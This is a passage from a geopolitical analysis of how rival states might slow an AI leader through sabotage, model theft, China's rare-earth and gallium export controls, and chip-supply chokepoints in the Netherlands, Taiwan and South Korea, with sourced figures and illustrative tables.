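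Resilient data centres would benefit the leader more than its rivals. If American data centres could survive any attack, China would lose its means of slowing American AI and would have to rely on its nuclear forces instead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to treat such fortification as evidence of a bid for dominance. A government that began fortifying could therefore provoke an attack before it finished the work.

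### The closing window

A state has to detect a dangerous project and act before the project succeeds. Barnett and Scher compare the time this takes with the leader's breakout time, which is the time it needs to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Suppose spies need six weeks to confirm that recursive self-improvement has begun, and leaders need two more to decide. If the saboteur already has access to the target's network, it can act after eight weeks. If it has to spend another six months getting in, it can act after about 34 weeks.

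| Length of the recursion | Access prepared in advance | Access prepared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks too late | 32 weeks too late |
| 3 months | 5 weeks to spare | 21 weeks too late |
| 12 months | 44 weeks to spare | 18 weeks to spare |

These times are illustrative, but they show why the speed of a recursion matters. Abecassis fears that it could go too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts have it taking months to years, which would leave them time. A state that wants to threaten sabotage also has to break into its rival's networks in peacetime, and the rival may mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

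Very slow recursive self-improvement would help a saboteur less than the table suggests, because there might be nothing worth stopping. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one state could become dominant. Sabotage is therefore most useful against progress that is fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for them to notice.

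The saboteur's tools may also stop working while it waits. The leader can use each new model to find flaws in its own networks, and each repair may shut out an intruder who has spent years getting in. Early in a project, for example, a rival might be only 30 per cent sure that the project was dangerous but have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. A year later it might be 90 per cent sure but have only a 20 per cent chance of stopping it. Such a rival would probably attack something harmless if it acted early and fail if it waited for good evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could prevent them from striking at all.

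Training is the best time to attack because the finished model is a file that its owner can copy. Once copies exist in several secure places, destroying a data centre no longer destroys the AI. The leader still needs chips to run it, so attacks could limit how much work the AI does, but they would have to continue as long as the leader kept rebuilding.

A weaker state could also steal the same file. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, given current security. Theft would narrow the gap without destroying anything, and the United States would be less likely to go to war over it. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on. Better security would block theft too, probably at about the same time as it blocked covert sabotage.

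Sabotaging a project repeatedly is harder than doing it once. Barnett and Scher ask whether a saboteur might run out of methods as the defender learns from each attack what to repair. If a state had six methods that each worked once and caused a two-month delay, it could set the leader back by a year. Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. War games reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them, so this is only weak evidence about a real conflict.

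If covert methods failed, a rival that still wanted to stop the project would have to use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence based only on the threat of missile strikes would be dangerously unstable. The rival would have lost the milder options that let it signal its alarm without killing anyone, and would have to choose between openly attacking a nuclear power and doing nothing.

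Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the breakout time instead, by agreeing to dismantle some data centres and chip factories. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped existing warships. But this would work less well as AI improves. A state that already had AI able to automate research might break out quickly even with little computing power, so the two sides might also have to delete their best models. Neither could easily check that the other had kept no copy.

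## China's rare-earth export controls, 2025 and 2026

A state that cannot safely sabotage a rival's AI project may still be able to withhold materials that the rival's factories need. In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earths, a group of 17 metals used mainly in powerful magnets. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States and Europe were running short of them. The dispute is the best recent evidence on whether a nonmilitary threat can change American policy, including policy on AI chips.

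### Hubs and chokepoints

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the idea of "weaponized interdependence" in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that businesses looking for efficiency converge on a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). For example, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it threatened to penalize foreign firms that had no American offices. The threat was serious because those firms depended on the American financial network.

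A government that controls a hub also needs laws that let it dictate how the hub is used. In 2020, China passed an Export Control Law, which CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes as the first Chinese export-control law to claim authority over firms outside the country.

Rare earths fit the theory imperfectly. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell, and they treat reliance on another country's exports as a separate, older source of power. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, offers a better test for goods. A true chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, no quick substitute, and much more harm to the target than to the state imposing the cut-off. Medical masks failed this test because, although the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, American factories quadrupled their N95 output within a year.

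### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they occur together and are chemically so alike that separating them takes a long series of steps. A refinery turns the mixed ore into individual oxides, other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys, and a magnet factory presses and heats powdered alloy to make magnets.

China's share of rare-earth production rises at each stage from mining to magnets. The four elements that matter most for magnets are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China mined 60 per cent of the world's supply of these elements in 2024, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the strongest type of permanent magnet. In 2005 it made only about half of those magnets.

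The United States mines far more rare earths than it refines, which limits how much its mines help. It mined 51,000 tonnes in 2025, the second most of any country, but Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, a report for the US Geological Survey (USGS), estimates that it produced only 8,900 tonnes of separated compounds and metals. It is weakest in the "heavy" rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. It imports all of these that it uses, about 100 tonnes in 2025, according to Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*. Even at the price of terbium oxide, the most expensive listed there at about $1,010 a kilogram, those imports would have cost only about $100 million.

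Small quantities of rare earths are used in many important machines. Rare-earth magnets drive electric cars, industrial robots, and the fans and hard disks in data centres. Chip factories use yttrium oxide to protect the chambers in which plasma etches patterns into silicon. Samarium-cobalt magnets keep their strength when hot, so missile and aircraft makers use them.

China also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths. The Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers* puts China's share at about 99 per cent for raw gallium and 60 per cent for germanium. AI processors are made mainly of silicon. Gallium is used in chips for radar, radio and power supplies, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared sights. A Raytheon executive quoted in CSIS's *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* called gallium nitride "foundational" to nearly all the advanced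 defence technology the company makes.

Cutting off these materials would slow the construction of new data centres and weapons, but it would not switch off the AI a leader already had, because a running data centre needs few of them.

### From licences to a truce

China's recent controls on minerals began with a dispute over chips. In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again.

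The rare-earth controls were broader. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which required export licences for seven elements, including samarium, dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing some of them. The rule took effect the same day and applied to buyers in every country. Exports fell sharply in April and May while officials worked through the applications. Some carmakers cut production or closed factories temporarily. Evli's *Mutually assured recession* reports that Ford had to shut its Chicago plant in May.

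China eventually granted licences and exports recovered, but on 9 October it announced much wider controls. These added five more elements and required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods made outside China. A product could need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. China would have refused all licences for military users, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

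The translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that foreign exporters would also have had to pass a declaration of compliance to each new recipient. Most of the foreign-goods rules were due to start on 1 December. They would have made China much more like the hubs that Farrell and Newman describe, because it would have kept authority over the material as it passed from one factory to the next. Beijing could also have learned from the paperwork who used its rare earths and for what, which is the panopticon effect. Washington has long applied similar rules to foreign products made with American technology. Farrell told The New York Times that China had learned to "take a leaf from the U.S. playbook".

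In response, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software exports. He and Xi Jinping then agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium and germanium sales until 27 November 2026. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent.

The two governments described the deal differently. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, the White House said that China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's notice suspended only the December 2024 ban and left the 2023 licensing requirements in place. The April 2025 rare-earth controls also stayed in force, although China began giving selected exporters general licences, which cover repeated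 shipments.

Trump and Xi met again in September 2026 and agreed on the channel for AI incidents, but the minerals truce was still due to expire on 10 November. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China's ban on sales to American military users remains.

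The next day Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Trump and Xi were to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce was due to expire.

### What Washington gave up

China's earlier retaliation did not deter Trump from imposing tariffs in April 2025. Beijing had already banned gallium sales, so he had reason to expect a response. The rare-earth controls are better judged by whether they then made him reverse or avoid other measures. The table lists the main American measures on chips, chip software and listed firms.

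| American measure | What happened to it | Link to rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for exports of chip-design software, May 2025 | Lifted in early July 2025 | Strong: Washington lifted them after China agreed to release more magnets |
| Ban on Nvidia's H20 AI chip, April 2025 | Reversed in July 2025 | Fairly strong: the US commerce secretary tied it to the magnet deal, but Nvidia had also lobbied for it |
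| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Delayed for a year in November 2025 | Strong: part of the Busan truce |
| Threatened ban on critical software, October 2025 | Not imposed | Strong, but the threat was itself an answer to China's October rules |
| Ban on Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip | Eased in December 2025 | Weak: China had already suspended its October rules |
| Ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Kept at the Busan truce | None |
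| Limits on Chinese firms' use of AI chips in data centres abroad | Being tightened in November 2026 | Suggests a limit to what the threat deters |

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell certain goods without a licence. The Affiliates Rule would have extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes the rule's delay as part of an exchange for the suspension of China's October rules.

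This exchange was more even than it looks, because the American rule was less than two weeks old when China announced its own, and both sides then suspended their new measures. China mostly restored the situation of mid-September. It did better in the summer, when Washington gave up existing restrictions on software and the H20 while China kept its licensing system.

Trump faced other pressures besides rare earths. American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent in April 2025, which nearly stopped trade between the two countries and threatened to empty American shops before Christmas. Evli argues that this damage quickly led to the first truce. Some American officials also had other reasons for wanting to sell China more chips. Fishman quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument that the United States should get China "addicted" to American chips, while Secretary of State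 Marco Rubio and others wanted tighter limits. The magnet shortage strengthened Lutnick's side in this existing debate.

The access China gained through the H20 decision was also worth less than it first appeared. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Beijing had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia had no plans to ship any to China.

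The most advanced chips stayed off limits to China after the Busan meeting, and a year later Washington was moving to restrict Chinese use of AI chips in other countries. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) quotes a UBS analyst who says Beijing has warned of countermeasures if the plan goes ahead. If Washington imposes the restrictions anyway, the rare-earth threat will have failed to deter a measure aimed at Chinese AI.

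Even so, the threat is believable in disputes where a nuclear threat would not be. Few would believe that China would start a nuclear war over an export rule, but it has already shown that it will withhold magnets over one. In the earlier model, this puts w, the chance that the victim orders retaliation, close to 1. China can also control how much damage it does, since officials can approve most licences, delay them or refuse them all.

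Withholding rare earths appears to cost China little in lost sales, but it risks American retaliation. Fishman estimates that China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. He compares this with a USGS estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of neodymium would cost the United States more than $600 billion. This comparison leaves out the cost of retaliation to China. A 100 per cent tariff or a cut-off of chip software would cost it far more than the lost magnet sales, and Beijing has to weigh that risk before it refuses a licence.

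### How much a cut-off would hurt

The largest estimates of the damage probably overstate it. IEA (2026) calculates that China's October rules, fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. That figure is the value of goods that depend on rare earths, and manufacturers with stocks or other suppliers could still make some of them.

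CSIS cites a 2022 USGS analysis which found that losing 30 per cent of the gallium supply could cut American output by $602 billion, or 2.1 per cent. China banned all gallium sales to the United States for most of 2025, but no loss close to that forecast occurred. USGS's *Gallium* (2026) estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, at an average price about 30 per cent higher. Since China makes 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, much of this metal had probably come from China through other countries. Some users may still have suffered, as imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by 24 per cent.

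The ban therefore failed mainly because metal is easy to resell. China's October 2025 rules would have made reselling rare earths harder by controlling what foreign buyers did with them. But Chinese officials would have had to rely largely on foreign companies' own declarations, so it is doubtful that they could have enforced a 0.1 per cent threshold in factories around the world.

The magnet shortage of spring 2025 was more damaging than the gallium ban because buyers had little time to react. Carmakers order magnets of a particular shape and strength, which few factories outside China can make. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the price of a car by only 0.1 per cent. Carmakers would gladly pay that, but they cannot sell a car without the motor that the magnets go into.

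### Whether the threat wears out

Each use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to escape it. Fishman therefore says that a state that wants to deter an attack should build up its rival's dependence and hold the threat in reserve. China has instead used its rare-earth controls repeatedly, and buyers have responded.

Japan's experience suggests that ending dependence on Chinese rare earths can take a very long time. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat's collision with Japanese patrol vessels near contested islands, China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japanese companies redesigned products and found other suppliers, and the IEA reports that government and industry eventually cut the country's demand for rare earths by 30 per cent. Yet when China tightened controls in January 2026 on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, the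 IEA still saw a risk to Japan's supply. China's share of magnet production had also kept growing, because governments elsewhere lost interest once prices fell. Molycorp, the American company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015.

The US government has tried to prevent a repeat of this by guaranteeing a price. In July 2025 the Defense Department promised MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The oxide's market price averaged $69 that year, and the guarantee makes it hard for China to drive the company out of business by selling cheaply. In August the department also lent it $150 million for a plant to separate heavy rare earths. In November a US government agency approved a $465 million loan to expand production at a mine in Brazil that is rich in dysprosium and terbium.

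These efforts have begun to increase supply outside China. American output of separated rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 800 tonnes in 2023 to 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025. New American projects and higher Malaysian output slightly reduced China's share of refining, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). But no American company produced heavy rare earths in steady commercial quantities in 2025, so progress has been slowest in the materials that China restricted in April 2025.

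The rest of the supply chain lags too. The next table gives the IEA's 2035 projections for magnet rare earths outside China. The middle column counts existing plants and their planned expansions, and the last column adds every new project that companies have announced.

| Stage | Share of demand that existing plants could meet | Capacity with all announced projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | Over 50,000 tonnes |
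| Refining | About 25% | Under 40,000 tonnes |
| Magnets | Well below 20% | About 18,000 tonnes |

If these plans hold, countries outside China will mine almost three times as much magnet material as they can turn into magnets. They would have to send much of the rest to China for processing, so the chokepoint would remain. The IEA puts the cost of meeting all their demand at about $60 billion over ten years. That is small compared with the value of the production at risk, but refining projects outside China cost 20 to 150 per cent more to build, and some equipment takes years to arrive. Only one company outside China sells the machine for an important step in making heat-resistant magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

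Forecasts of when the United States will no longer be vulnerable to China's rare-earth controls vary widely. In November 2026 Trump said the United States would catch up with China within ten months, which seems unlikely given the shortage of magnet factories. Bessent has suggested two years. Fishman notes that a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to start producing.

Stockpiles are a quicker remedy. The IEA estimates that stockpiling a year of exposed imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. The United States planned in 2025 to buy up to 300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide and 450 tonnes of magnet blocks, but its government had no stockpile of heavy rare earths. Carmakers also cannot stockpile magnets for models they have not yet designed.

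China can also make stockpiling harder without breaking the truce. Its rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20 per cent below their 2022 to 2024 average, according to Chinese customs data cited in Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026). The IEA found dysprosium and terbium selling in Europe for about five times the Chinese price. Tight supply leaves buyers with little to stockpile, though the high prices also reward anyone who builds a refinery outside China.

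The April controls apply to every country, so they have given America's allies a reason to cooperate with the United States, much as Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours did. In early 2026 Vice President JD Vance brought together ministers from more than 50 countries to discuss breaking China's hold on critical minerals.

An AI leader might end its dependence on Chinese rare earths sooner than these plans suggest, because AI could search for magnets that need no dysprosium or design better ways to separate the metals. If the United States needed two years to replace Chinese supplies and had stocks for one, a complete cut-off would leave it short for a year. If AI halved that replacement time, the stocks would last until the new factories opened. But the IEA identifies the move from laboratory to commercial production as a major hurdle, and better software cannot by itself train magnet workers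 or deliver furnaces. China could also use AI to improve its own refining, and it has far more plants in which to test the results.

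## Chip supply as leverage: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Nexperia

China's rare earths go into a data centre's fans and hard disks, but the processors come from a supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. All three are far behind the United States in AI models, but American companies could make very few leading AI chips without them. In principle, this gives them more leverage over an AI leader than China has. However, they depend on the United States for defence and much of their technology, and none of them is known to have threatened to cut off its supply.

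### What each of them supplies

Factories build a chip in layers and print the pattern of each layer with light, a process called lithography. The smallest feature that a machine can print is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather light, and k reflects other refinements. If k is 0.3, an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print features of about 12 nanometres in one exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses 193-nanometre light, reach about 43.

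The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and says it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Germany could therefore block the supply of EUV machines too.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make processors that Nvidia and other American firms design. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent (the shares total 101 because of rounding).

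| Supplier | Product | Share | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | 100% | Probably over ten years for a newcomer; ASML itself needed almost ten to develop its latest type |
| Taiwan | Most advanced processors | 92% of capacity in 2019, probably lower now | Four to five years for a new factory |
| South Korea | HBM | About 83% of revenue | Probably two years or more for new plants, plus months of testing by customers |

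The figure for Taiwan's share is an old estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and covers chips with features below 10 nanometres. The time for a new factory is based on TSMC's first plant in Arizona, which the company announced in May 2020 and brought into volume production at the end of 2024. The time given for South Korea is a guess.

Other memory makers have little ordinary production that they could switch to HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that the two Korean firms also had 67 per cent of the whole market for DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made from, while Micron had 21 per cent. Even an experienced maker can be slow to satisfy customers. In 2026, problems with SK hynix's newest HBM delayed mass production to the third quarter.

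Making AI chips requires the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so any one of them could stop most production even if the other two wanted to keep selling. Oil is different, because when one exporter stops selling, others can pump more.

### Why a cut-off works slowly

As with rare earths, the leader would lose future growth but keep its existing data centres, whereas a missile attack would destroy them.

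How much the leader would lose depends on how fast its computing power was growing and how quickly its chips fail. The next table sets its computing power at 100 on the day of the cut-off. It assumes, for illustration, that this power doubled over the previous year and that one chip in ten fails each year. The factories would have delivered 55 units in that year, 50 for growth and 5 for replacement.

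| What stops | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| New lithography machines | 145 | 186 | 222 |
| New machines and servicing of old ones | 145 | 158 | 156 |
| Korean memory | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All new chips | 90 | 81 | 73 |

If the leader could get no new chips, after a year it would have only 10 per cent less computing power than at the start, but 55 per cent less than if supply had continued. If South Korea alone stopped selling memory, Micron's 18 per cent of current output would be just enough to replace the chips that failed.

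The second row assumes that chip factories keep producing at last year's rate with the machines they have. This probably understates their output, since better chip designs would get more computing power out of the same machines. About 95 per cent of the machines ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

But installed machines need spare parts, software updates and engineers. ASML earned €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025 from servicing and upgrading them. The third row assumes that, without servicing, output halves each year after the first. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that the share of Chinese factories' chips that are usable would start to fall 12 to 18 months after servicing stopped.

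A chip cut-off is therefore a poor way to stop an attack that the leader can launch now. The leader could move chips from commercial work to military use, and better software would get more out of them. A cut-off would be more useful against a plan that takes years, such as a disarming strike that Pimpale expects to require two to five years of construction first.

A cutoff would also help the leader's rivals. In the last row of the table, a rival that began with a quarter of the leader's computing power and kept doubling it would overtake the leader in about 21 months. If Taiwan cut off the United States, the main beneficiary could be China, the country Taiwan fears most.

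China's own experience shows how slowly a cut-off works. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese companies turned to DUV machines and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. By exposing each wafer several times, they make chips with finer features than a single exposure allows, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, though at higher cost and with more defects. After seven years without EUV machines, China was only about seven months behind the United States in AI, by Pimpale's estimate. Chinese firms also had some access to American chips, so the size of that gap does not isolate the effect of the ban.

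### Why Washington can doubt the threat

A country that cut off supplies would lose money immediately. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports estimates by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung and SK hynix sold $16.3 billion of HBM between July and September 2026. That is almost five times what China earned from rare earths and magnets in all of 2024. A complete halt would cost South Korea more than $5 billion a month while American data centres kept running.

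The Netherlands would have to hurt ASML's customers in other countries to retaliate against American AI. Tom's Hardware reports that only 12 per cent of ASML's machines went to the United States in 2025, because the factories that supply American firms are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. Those two countries accounted for half of ASML's sales, or about €16.5 billion.

All three also need American protection. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier, keeps troops in South Korea and leads the alliance that defends the Netherlands. It also supplies parts and designs. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and chip designers around the world rely on American software.

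The United States can also restrict sales of certain foreign-made products under the Foreign Direct Product Rule if American technology, software or equipment went into making them. In 2020 it used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. According to a commentary in Taiwan's United Daily News, many Taiwanese chip companies use American equipment and software, so they must check who their customers are and where the chips will end up. The rule cannot force TSMC to supply Nvidia, but if Taiwan stopped selling to American firms, Washington could use the rule to keep Taiwan from selling the same chips to China instead.

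The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 and now before Congress, would extend this power. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If they refused, Washington could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China. Aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie* (2026) puts ASML's expected Chinese sales for 2026 at about €9 billion, a fifth of its total, and says that Congress may attach the bill to the annual defence law in December.

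According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Some Dutch critics call ASML Europe's strongest geopolitical lever and complain that their government gives in to pressure from Washington.

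So far the Netherlands has protested and lobbied but is not known to have threatened to withhold EUV machines from American factories. This suggests that w, the chance that a state carries out its threat, is low here, though the Dutch may see no need for threats while the bill might still fail. The chance would rise if the United States abandoned or attacked one of these countries, because that country would then have no American protection left to lose.

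### Nexperia and the power of cheap chips

Simple chips can also give a country leverage. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Many of these chips cost only a few cents. Before the dispute, Nexperia sent wafers to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them.

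In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, saying it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. In October a Dutch court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. China retaliated by temporarily banning exports of the chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers soon ran short. Honda, for example, halted production at a factory in Mexico. The Netherlands suspended its order in November 2025, and The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the shortage eased after both governments reversed their measures.

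The ban worked, as China's restrictions on magnets had, because carmakers could not finish cars without the chips and needed time to test a substitute. China got only part of what it wanted. The Dutch government backed down, but Dutch courts did not, and Wingtech has not regained control. China and the United States agreed their trade truce during the same weeks, which may have helped end the ban.

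The company has been split along national lines ever since. *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025 and have been approving Chinese wafer suppliers to replace the European ones. In August 2026, a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in these subsidiaries until August 2029, which makes it difficult to settle the dispute by dividing the company.

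In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech denies this. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* describes a proposal by the court-appointed managers to leave Wingtech with the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech refused. On 11 November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech will appeal and says the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

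Each side is losing leverage over the other. Once the Chinese plants have enough local wafers, the Nijmegen head office can no longer halt their production by withholding its wafers. If Nexperia packages enough chips outside China, another Chinese export ban will do less harm. The leverage was greatest in October 2025, when neither half of the company could do without the other and carmakers had not prepared for a shortage.

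The dispute also suggests that less prominent countries could have some leverage over an AI leader. In September 2026, 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia, presumably for assembly into finished products.

### Whether Taiwan's factories protect it

Taiwan's leaders present its chips as a reason to trust the island. "We use technology to connect with the world, not to control it," Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

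According to the "silicon shield" argument, Taiwan's chip factories protect it without any such threat. China would hesitate to invade because a war would cut off chips its own economy uses, and the United States would be more likely to defend Taiwan because American AI depends on its factories.

The first part of the argument is a form of deterrence by punishment that doesn't require anyone to order retaliation. An invasion would probably stop production even if no missile hit a factory, since TSMC relies on foreign parts, software and engineers. In the 2021 article *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan make this certain by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded.

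The weakness is that American export controls already deny China the most advanced chips, so China would lose less of its AI than the United States would. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the AI race might even welcome the destruction of the factories. China would still lose the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan, and a war would badly damage its trade.

Lyle Goldstein (2026) criticises the argument from the American side in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He warns that the United States could go to war with a nuclear power over factories that the war would probably ruin.

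Washington has been trying to reduce its dependence. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of American investment, and it now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. Taiwan is also raising $4 billion for an industrial park in Texas for its smaller suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. The United States has been the one making threats in this relationship. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that tariffs were coming for companies that do not make chips in the United States.

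Taiwan is trying to keep enough of the industry at home to remain indispensable. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the government will work to keep the newest technology on the island. President Trump has claimed the United States could win half the world chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that American capacity would not match that of Taiwan, where TSMC plans 16 factories, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

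Kung may well be right, but American factories could weaken the shield long before they match Taiwan's. In the earlier example, the leader needs 10 units a year to replace failed chips, less than a fifth of the 55 that factories deliver at the time of the cut-off. If Taiwan's output stopped, American plants making 10 units a year would keep the country's computing power from shrinking. To keep doubling that computing power, they would have to make 110 units in the first year. They would still need Korean memory, Dutch servicing and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC also plans to expand this packaging in Taiwan.

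Stockpiles could delay some of the effects of a cutoff. If the leader held six months of deliveries in reserve, it would have about 118 units a year after losing all new chips, instead of 90. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and data-centre owners want to install them at once. Suppliers also have little spare capacity. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, an article on flash memory, reports that SK hynix has promised at least half of its capacity for those two years to 14 large customers.
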